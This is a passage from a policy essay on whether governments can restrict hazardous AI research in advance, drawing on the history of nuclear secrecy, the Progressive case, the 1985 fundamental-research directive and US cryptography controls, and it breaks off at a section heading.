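# Can hazardous AI research be identified and restricted before its results are known?

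## The question and the ways a restriction can be triggered

Governments sometimes impose prior restrictions on science, limiting work before anyone knows what it will find. The United States imposed one on the science of nuclear weapons in 1946, and later tried others on cryptography and on experiments with dangerous viruses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate. Some researchers fear that certain lines of AI work will lead to systems that nobody can control, or that will help a small group kill a great many people, and they want governments to stop that work early. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies supported a version of this idea by signing an open letter that asked the US government to back tools for deliberately limiting the pace of automated AI development.

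A regulator who must decide whether to restrict research before its results are known can judge only a proposal, with its method, budget, staff and request for computers. Any danger lies in a result that even the scientists proposing the work don't know yet. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 mechanisms that could help governments make sure nobody is doing forbidden AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations and automated code review. Because the paper is about verification, Scher reasonably leaves aside which research to forbid. But an inspector with all 28 mechanisms would still need a description of the forbidden research, written before that research happens.

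### Three kinds of hazard

People who call a piece of AI research dangerous may be worried about quite different things, and a remedy for one worry does little for another.

Some research is dangerous to carry out. Suppose a team tests how well an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, rather than only answering questions) can break into computers, and someone leaves the practice network connected to the internet. The agent can cause harm during the test, whatever the team learns. The sensible control is to contain the experiment with an isolated network, a person watching, and a way to stop the agent, which doesn't require forbidding the subject.

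Other research is safe to carry out but produces a dangerous system. For example, a company might train a larger model by familiar methods without incident, and the finished model might be able to coach a novice through growing a pathogen. The danger begins when people use or steal the model, so isolating it during training would not help. The controls that matter are permission before the training run, tests before release, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy.

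Some research yields knowledge that others can use. Suppose a graduate student finds a way to train large models on thousands of ordinary computers scattered over many countries. The experiment hurts nobody, and the student's test model may be small and weak. But once the method is published, a determined group could use it to train a powerful model where no inspector would look. Scher gives decentralized training as an example of research that a treaty might prohibit because it would undermine the treaty's checks. Testing the student's model would not reveal this danger. The only points of control are the research and its publication, because nobody can take back a paper once people have read it.

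Biologists know these distinctions well. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for the US Congress of how health agencies review risky pathogen experiments, covers the risk that an enhanced virus gets out of a laboratory, accidentally or deliberately. It also describes separate federal policies for life-science work whose information, products or technologies someone could misuse. Laboratory security helps keep a virus from escaping, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a published method to make one.

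A single project can pose all of these hazards. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human input, is the obvious example. The process might run out of control, the successor might be dangerous, and the methods might leak.

### What brings a project under a rule

No authority can restrict all research, so it needs some fact that brings a particular project under the rule. That fact is the trigger.

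A category-based trigger applies a rule to any project that belongs to a listed subject or method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, uses this kind of trigger. Its Article VIII lists restricted research, including the design of more efficient AI chips. It divides the list into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent, and it exempts applied projects, in medicine for example, that do not advance general cognitive abilities. A category can cover a project as soon as somebody writes the proposal, before any money or computing time has gone into it. The exemption is a weak point because whether a medical project will advance general abilities depends partly on its result, which the official reading the proposal has to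 guess.

A compute-based trigger depends on how much arithmetic a project uses. It usually measures training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this in advance, so the trigger can act when the developer plans a run, or at the latest when the running total crosses the threshold. The trigger requires no judgment about the content of the work, but it also can't distinguish hazardous work from harmless work. It can miss small projects too. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods that went into two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large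 ones, so a researcher who wants to confirm an idea at full scale needs far more chips and becomes easier to detect. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to catch the confirmation of an idea than its discovery.

An outcome-based trigger depends on what a system has shown it can do, or on harm it has caused. It cannot apply until someone has built and tested the system, or until the system has hurt someone. That is too late to restrict the original project in advance. A regulator can still restrict later steps, such as a larger version or a public release, before they happen, and can use evidence from the existing system to decide.

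Conduct rules can be applied without predicting a project's results. They limit how people carry out research on any subject, for instance by specifying which AI models may assist or who must observe the work, and they apply from the start of a project to its end. Because they don't depend on where the research is heading, a laboratory can follow all of them and still publish dangerous results.

Proposals often use several of these approaches together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) combines licenses above a compute threshold with prohibitions on capabilities such as AI self-improvement and bans on specific lines of algorithmic research, meaning work on methods that make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train or run. It adds something close to a conduct rule, in which the written specification for a model's behavior would forbid the model to help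 speed up AI research. The paper describes the combination as "defense in depth", which is a reasonable hedge because each layer has a known weakness.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The triggers differ most in when they act. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the drawbacks of acting early and of acting late. While a technology is young, society could easily control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, people and firms have built around the technology, and control has become, in his words, "costly and slow". A category-based trigger applies at the early stage, when the harms are poorly understood, and an outcome-based trigger applies at the late stage, when control is harder. A compute threshold falls somewhere between.

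The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a current version of Collingridge's dilemma for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The risk of entrenching bad measures is an addition to Collingridge's argument. People come to support and rely on rules just as they do technologies, so a bad early restriction may be as hard to remove as a bad product.

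Collingridge's answers to his dilemma were mostly about staying able to change course by making decisions that can be corrected, keeping several technical options open, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these answers. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise calls for AI governance that adapts as evidence comes in. For research, this would mean restrictions that officials can narrow or lift without a new statute. This approach helps less with hazardous knowledge. A government can recall a product at great expense, but it cannot recall an algorithm that ten thousand people have downloaded, and in that case waiting for evidence means losing control entirely.

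Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives some reason to think that research risks are easier to control than risks from finished products. Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines both in past cases. These include the early gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s, attempts to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle collider experiments that some feared might set off a catastrophe. In these cases, knowledge was very poor and experts disagreed about whether there was any risk at all, but control was strong. Public agencies paid for much of the work and could attach conditions, the researchers knew one another, and the collider experiments could happen at only two sites. Parson is careful about calling these cases successes, since the absence of a disaster may have been luck.

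The same article lists AI among weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities. Rules aimed at such a name tend to cover some activities they shouldn't and miss others they should, and people can escape them with small changes in technique, as happened with clumsy legislative bans on cloning. AI research seems to combine the worst of both groups. Knowledge is about as poor as it was for the flu experiments, and the strong controls are largely missing, because private companies pay for most of the leading work and a useful experiment may need only a few chips. Parson would still intervene early, because once a capability is cheap and widespread, we can only hope for the best. But controls adopted with so little knowledge have to be adjustable, and they shift authority from elected bodies to technical ones.

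### Why rare hazards defeat good reviewers

In a hypothetical example, a regulator reviews 10,000 proposed projects in advance, and 10 of them are hazardous. The reviewers are very good, catching 90% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flagging only 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag 9 hazardous projects and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so under 2% of the flagged projects would be hazardous.

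The main difficulty is the rarity of hazardous projects, not the reviewers' skill. Suppose reviewers flag 90% of hazardous projects and 5% of harmless ones. If a share p of projects is hazardous, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). When p is tiny, most flags fall on harmless projects. The table keeps the reviewers' flag rates fixed and varies only p.

| Invented case | Projects reviewed | Hazardous | Hazardous and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
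|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards are rare | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | about 500 | under 2% |
| Hazards are ten times as common | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One project in ten is hazardous | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| All ten hazards lie in a few known laboratories | 200 | 10 | 9 | about 10 | about half |

To reach the last row's accuracy without narrowing the search, the reviewers would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless project in a thousand, instead of one in twenty.

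The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes a similar calculation for lie detectors. It assumes a test more accurate than any real polygraph, given to 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If the test is set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail, including 8 spies. With a stricter standard for failing anyone, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. When the same test is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty. The report concludes that the base rate, the share of real cases among the people tested, matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing.

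For AI, much therefore depends on how concentrated the dangerous work is. If it happens in a handful of places, a regulator can ignore nearly everyone else. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI (systems at or near the highest general capability of their time), though estimates run from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Scher's figure favors a narrow search, but the finding about small experiments weighs against one. So does the prospect that AI systems will do much of the research, since anyone with a copy of such a system could run it outside the known laboratories. In the table's last row, if two of the ten hazardous projects move elsewhere, the reviewers find about seven.

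What a flag triggers also matters, since five hundred refusals would be a disaster for a field but the same number of requests for more information would be a nuisance. The National Research Council advised using a failed polygraph only to open a further inquiry, and noted that medicine can tolerate a crude first screen because a better test usually follows. A research proposal looks more like the polygraph case, because a second committee mostly reads the same pages as the first.

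Real reviewers rarely flag papers as often as the invented ones. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as open to misuse and rejected none for that reason. At a 5% rate, the editors would have flagged about 3,700. So few flags hinder science very little, but we can't tell from them whether the other submissions were harmless or the editors missed some that were open to misuse.

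### Five tests

These difficulties suggest five tests for any trigger, whether it consists of a list of subjects or a count of FLOP.

1. Missed hazards: how much dangerous work gets through? This is hard to measure, because a hazard that nobody flagged and that has not yet caused harm looks exactly like harmless work.
2. Harmless work caught: how many innocent projects does the trigger stop or delay for each dangerous one?
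3. Timing: does it act while control is still possible? Biology offers a warning. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes how reviewers would ideally spot the potential for misuse early in a project, while in practice many concerns surface only when scientists are about to publish.
4. Ease of evasion: can a researcher escape by renaming the work, splitting it up, using fewer chips or moving abroad? A trigger need not be airtight to have an effect. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and labels the figure speculative.
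5. Cost to science: what do researchers lose in time, money and openness, and who leaves the field or never enters it? Some of this cost falls on people whom no reviewer ever flags. The National Research Council warned that fear of a false positive could keep good people out of security agencies altogether, and a graduate student choosing a subject can make the same calculation.

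## Nuclear secrecy and the fundamental-research exemption, 1946–1985

American physicists began restricting nuclear findings before their government asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists saw that the reaction might power a bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers. He failed, partly because of trouble communicating with the leading French group, but by June 1940 a scientists' committee was reviewing papers on fission before publication. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, judges that the most important paper withheld was probably a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water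 instead. The American experiments continued throughout, as the physicists restricted only who could read about them.

### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress turned this voluntary practice into law and made it much broader. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* used a purely category-based trigger. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate power.

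Unlike other government secrets, which become classified when an official decides they should be, Restricted Data is classified as soon as it exists, so officials call it "born classified" or "born secret". A private person with no connection to the government can create it by working from library books. Quist points out that someone without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

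The Act punished people who passed on the data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but it did not forbid anyone to work out such data. The penalty was up to ten years in prison, but could be life imprisonment or death if the person intended to injure the country. Anyone who invented something useful for making fissionable material or atomic weapons had to report it to the new Atomic Energy Commission, usually within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application.

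Congress had considered a narrower rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the "related technical information". Even though the bomb already existed, legislators couldn't write a rule that separated the science from the hazard, so the final law covered both kinds of information and left the Commission to release whatever was safe.

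An overly broad rule needs someone to narrow it. At first the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect national defense. In 1954 Congress relaxed the test to "undue risk" and ordered a continuous review of what could be released. Applying the rule to private work also required an official's judgment. Under regulations from 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally decide, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned a laser method for separating isotopes. Although the statute may make information secret from the moment it is created, in practice the information already exists by the time an official notices it.

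### Why a subject rule could work for nuclear weapons

The Commission also controlled materials, so a physicist who ignored the secrecy rules still had nothing to build a bomb with. It owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it in quantity. Researchers could run small production facilities, but only if these could not yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could also give researchers material in amounts too small for a weapon. These limits were quantity thresholds, much like a compute threshold.

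Besides this scarcity of material, the subject rule had three advantages: there were few routes to a bomb, the important data were recognizable, and production took large facilities. AI research shares these conditions only partly.

1. Few routes. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only a handful of processes produce either. Hiding one process, or one measurement, could cost a rival years. AI developers can reach similar performance through many combinations of data, model design and training method, so a ban on one technique leaves the others available.
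2. Recognizable data. A figure for the output of an enrichment plant has few uses outside nuclear work, and a trained official can see what it is. A method that halves the cost of training a model looks the same whether the model will translate menus or design toxins.
3. Scarce materials. Advanced AI chips are hard to make, which gives governments some hold over them. But companies own them in great numbers and rent them out by the hour.
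4. Large facilities. Here AI comes closest, because training a frontier model takes a large data center that is hard to hide, although small experiments elsewhere may supply the methods.

The nuclear field also had few people outside the government's reach. When the Commission objected to parts of a 1950 *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four stopped. This was a prior restriction on the research itself. The companies had begun the work under Commission permits, so officials knew whom to ask. An agency that wanted to halt a line of AI research would first have to find everyone doing it.

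It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved, because controls on material were in force at the same time, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 anyway. The harm it did is a little clearer. The wartime rule that people should know only what their jobs required delayed the bomb project at least once, and allegedly came close to causing a nuclear accident at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by hiding the hazard from people who worked there.

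### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about government secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, and put together a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, to check the facts. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and in March 1979 the government sued.

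The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block only disclosures that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Morland's article was a harder case because nobody accused him of using stolen documents. The government argued that public facts could become restricted once a writer combined them in a sufficiently harmful way. In *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) replied that every invention combines known facts, so the theory would make any invention in the atomic field government property. Goodale was an executive of the New York Times Company, which had fought the Pentagon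 Papers case, but his objection does not depend on that affiliation. The objection applies more strongly to AI, where many advances recombine published methods.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes heavy industry and skilled scientists. But the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," while wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe a cherished right but could be corrected later.

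This is a serious argument for acting before the evidence is complete, and people now make similar arguments about AI. Its weakness is that it largely leaves out probability. A judge who weighs the worst imaginable outcome of publishing against the ordinary harm of a delay will choose delay for nearly any research with a catastrophic worst case. Warren did find that publication could materially shorten some countries' path to a bomb, but the further inference that this could lead to annihilation was his own.

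His finding about public sources did not hold up. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe in *Born Secret* how the secret was scattered across the open literature. *Encyclopedia Americana* had printed a revealing diagram by the bomb designer Edward Teller, and the government had mistakenly declassified a 1956 weapons report. DeVolpi and his colleagues gave evidence against the government's case, so they are not neutral, but one of their complaints is hard to dismiss. Morland's description was an amateur's guess until government officials stated in public affidavits during the lawsuit that it was essentially correct, which no reader could have deduced. Similarly, an agency that banned a specific AI training method could reveal to everyone else that the method was worth trying.

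The case ended because of a letter by Charles Hansen, a hobbyist and computer programmer in California. Hansen had run a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. The first entry that the Department of Energy classified would win. His letter, sent to a senator, described his own design, and a small Madison newspaper printed it on September 16, 1979. The Justice Department dropped its efforts to suppress the articles the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

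After the government dropped the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without deciding the main questions. The first was whether a law against "communicating" data applies to magazines. Goodale noted that a judge in the Pentagon Papers case had read similar words in the Espionage Act as excluding publication. The second was whether the government may control what a private citizen deduces from public sources. The third was whether the First Amendment protects technical information; the government had argued on appeal that it does not. Warren had ruled for the government on the first two, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. DeVolpi and colleagues observe that dropping the case let the government keep the born-secret doctrine intact. It also left a six-month restraint without any final judgment that it was lawful.

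Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, which matters for any attempt to use the case as a precedent for restricting AI research. He called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, although he added that he would have granted the order without one. No comparable statute makes AI research secret, and it is unclear whether the Constitution would permit one.

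### What the universities were leaking

The next dispute was about ordinary science. By the early 1980s US officials feared that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with American research, some of it gathered from journals, conferences and exchange visits. Officials discussed applying export controls to scientific communication. Academic cryptographers were already in their own dispute with the government. The National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to find out how much research was leaking to the Soviet Union.

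The National Academies' panel report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found a serious overall loss of technology but attributed "very little" of it to universities and open science. Six panel members with top-level security clearances had questioned the intelligence agencies. Their summary, Deutch, Killian and colleagues' *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (1982), cites a senior official's estimate that Soviet-bloc intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70% of the militarily useful technology obtained from the West. Most of the rest came through legal purchases and open publications, and a very small percentage came from direct exchanges between scientists and students. The panel saw no documented example of a loss resulting directly from open scientific communication among the critical cases it examined closely.

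That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Deutch and colleagues say that the agencies had concentrated on the larger channels and had not specifically studied the open one, and that tracing a particular Soviet weapon to a particular American idea would be very difficult. The agencies would probably have missed a leak of basic knowledge that took fifteen years to matter. The panel could therefore be fairly confident about near-term losses but much less confident about distant ones, and AI research may raise both concerns.

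The same memorandum contains rare figures on screening research plans in advance. A government committee screened proposed visits by scientists and students from Communist countries. It formally reviewed only about 7% of the programs and judged that about a third of those, or a little over 2% of the total, posed a significant problem. In most of these cases officials suggested a change to the program or itinerary, and the visit went ahead. This is about as well as advance screening can be expected to work, with few cases flagged and a mild response to each. It was possible because the visitors were identifiable and had described their plans. Intelligence officers' judgments of what was suspicious were less reliable. Some treated heavy library use as suspicious, though Deutch and colleagues note that most American researchers use libraries heavily.

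The panel also thought that officials were guarding published findings when they should have been guarding know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work. Journal articles rarely carry know-how, which people pick up by working beside others for months. A foreign engineer who spent a year in a microchip laboratory could therefore take home more of military value than one who read every paper the laboratory published. This distinction is less reassuring in AI, because researchers often publish the know-how itself as code that others can run the same day.

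### The gray area

Most university research, the panel concluded, should face no restrictions at all, and the government should consider classifying work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between the two lay a small "gray area". To fall into it, a technology had to meet all of four criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
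- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves techniques of production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

Even then the government could do only two things, both by written agreement. It could bar citizens of named countries from taking part directly in research it paid for, and it could ask to see certain manuscripts at the same time as the publisher. Officials would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

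Much AI research easily meets the first criterion, and training methods arguably meet the second. The third requires forecasting who would gain and how soon. Research doesn't meet the fourth if a capable laboratory outside the United States and its allies could produce the same result, and restricting it would then slow Americans without denying anyone the method. All four criteria assume that the danger is an adversary's gain. They don't cover research that might harm everyone, including the country that did it, which is the worry behind many proposals to restrict AI. The panel's preferred strategy, "security by accomplishment", has the same limit. It meant staying ahead through open science, as the free spread of knowledge about transistors had helped American industry do in the 1950s, but staying ahead offers little protection against a system that its makers can't control.

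The panel recommended drastically cutting the Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was meant to guide export controls. The list ran to about 700 pages and mixed specific hardware with generic descriptions of whole technologies. Part of it was classified, so some of the people it was meant to guide could not read it.

### The 1985 directive

President Ronald Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results organizations ordinarily keep to themselves for commercial or security reasons. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national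 security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is to use classification. Agencies must consider classification before awarding a grant or contract, and they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research except where a statute allows.

The directive cites the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of losses, but it leaves out the panel's gray area between open and classified research. An official reading a proposal must therefore either classify the project or leave it open. Agencies were also supposed to review existing grants periodically, so they could classify a project later, but by then its results might already have circulated. The rule requires the government to predict which projects will need classification. A vague suspicion that a project might turn out badly is not enough to restrict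 it, and researchers know from the start which rules apply to them.

Classifying a project can also mean moving it or losing the people best able to do it. The Corson panel noted that most universities will not take classified work, and that some others do it only off campus. An official who is unsure whether a project is hazardous therefore has a strong reason to leave it open. This approach restricts few harmless projects, but it also misses hazards that nobody can foresee at the proposal stage.

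The definition depends on whether people ordinarily publish the results, regardless of how dangerous they are. For AI, this means that if a university team and a company independently discover the same training method, the university's version is fundamental research and the company's is proprietary as long as the company keeps it secret. The exemption, which export regulations later adopted in their own wording, therefore protects the version that spreads most easily.

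The directive's rule on classification also covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains models with its own money. Ordinary classification doesn't cover that company's independent findings either because, as Quist explains, only Restricted Data includes information that the government neither owns nor controls. A separate law lets the government keep patent applications secret, but it doesn't affect a company that files none. The gap isn't unique to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* notes that recent research papers that raised security concerns fell outside the areas that classification and export controls traditionally regulated.

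## Cryptography controls and why they failed, 1977–2000

Academic cryptography was a test of whether the US government could restrict research that it neither owned nor classified. Cryptography is the science of making messages unreadable to anyone without the right key. Until the 1970s the most advanced American work was secret and belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA had reason to keep the research secret because a hostile government can use good encryption to hide its plans, but banks also need good encryption to protect payments sent over telephone lines.

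In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised RSA, in which each user publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second key that decrypts it. The inventors of this approach, called public-key cryptography, developed it without access to government secrets.

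### The letter and the patent orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the society, which was planning a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would speak. He warned that publishing such work might break the arms-export laws, which classed military cryptography as a munition that needed an export license. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

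Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman, a professor, to speak in place of his two graduate students, whom the university might find harder to defend. The students stood beside him on stage, and the government did nothing. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a clash by asking NSA staff which areas of cryptography to stay away from. They would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on interviews and a declassified NSA history. People could not follow guidance they were not allowed to see, as with the classified part of the Pentagon's technologies list.

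Patent law gave the government a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, even one made with private money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Violating it was punishable by a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and the order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another for the Phasorphone, which Reason's *Data Privacy* describes as a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. After protests and press coverage, officials lifted both orders within the year.

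A later secrecy order shows how crudely patent applications could be selected for military review. In 1986 Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, and two colleagues found a practical way for a person to prove knowledge of a secret, such as an access code, without revealing any of it. Their US patent application mentioned "potential military applications". According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, that phrase obliged the Patent Office to send the application to the defense agencies, and the Army asked for secrecy. An equally useful invention might never have reached the Army if its application had omitted the phrase. By the time the order arrived in January 1987, the inventors had presented the work at conferences in California and given talks in Europe and Israel. Officials withdrew the order within days of complaints from American computer scientists,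 apparently with the NSA's help.

### What the reviewers caught

The NSA also tried to judge research before it began. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic science, agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept unexplained objections. Around this time the NSA reviewed and approved a proposal from Rivest, who used the grant to develop RSA, which became one of the most important results in cryptography. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers were experts with a strong motive to find hazardous work, but Rivest could not have described RSA in the proposal because he had not yet invented it. This is only one case, and the historian already knew how the project had turned out.

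In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that openly publishing the probable results of new proposals from Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman feared that NSA money would lead to classification. The NSF funded both men but, as a condition of his grant, required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

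Inman had meanwhile sought a law to restrict cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. He settled for a voluntary system. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or delay, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, but nobody had to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that basic research was hard to distinguish from knowledge of working systems and that private companies' exposure to electronic spying was the greater danger to the country.

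Wallerstein reports that the NSA reviewed about 46 papers in the first period, found security implications in two, and settled both cases with the authors. Landau counts 35 papers by 1982, two of which were changed. By 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500, and the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work at its request. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the reviews had no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

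It is harder to say how much the reviews protected. The study group's members had no security clearances, so they could not judge for themselves how much secrecy was needed. The NSA worried mainly that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past it, and the two largest blockbusters, Diffie and Hellman's paper and RSA, had appeared before the review system existed.

Wallerstein also explains that cryptography was unusually easy to review because the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography every day and employed people who understood the papers. AI research lacks these advantages, since many thousands of people publish in it and no government agency understands it as well as that agency understood cryptography.

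Where review failed, the NSA could still use its influence as a customer. In 1989 Ralph Merkle designed new encryption methods at Xerox. According to Merkle's account in Gilmore (1989), *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Xerox stopped him from submitting a paper on them to a journal because the NSA had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Xerox had already been handing out copies for months. John Gilmore, a programmer who had a copy and sold nothing to the NSA, posted the text on an internet discussion network.

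### Forty bits

From the late 1980s the dispute moved from papers to products. Any company could sell strong encryption inside the United States, but exports needed a license. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which also covered weapons, and the NSA advised the department on cryptography. By the mid-1990s most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on that list. Products with keys of 40 bits or fewer could usually move to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, under terms the government had negotiated with software publishers in 1992.

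A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper must try keys until the message makes sense, on average half of them. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at two speeds. One million keys a second was a reasonable rate for a modest group of computers in the mid-1990s, and 90 billion was roughly the speed of a special-purpose machine built in 1998.

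| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

Inman later described the aim as a level of encryption that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break it. This works only while governments can break keys that others can't, which soon stopped being true of 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days, using idle machines at research institutions. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

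The 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had recommended to American business since 1977, lasted only slightly longer. Their length was a compromise. According to the National Research Council, it was cut from 128 bits in IBM's original design. According to the NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits in the final negotiation and IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Merkle had called 56 bits too small in a 1989 paper. The NSA was still defending the standard in 1992, when it told a reporter in written answers that it knew of no weakness in DES. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces those answers in full. In June 1997 thousands of volunteers with ordinary computers found a DES key after searching for several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

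A fixed numerical limit in a regulation becomes outdated as the price of computing falls. Limits on training compute also become outdated as better methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

### How strong encryption got out

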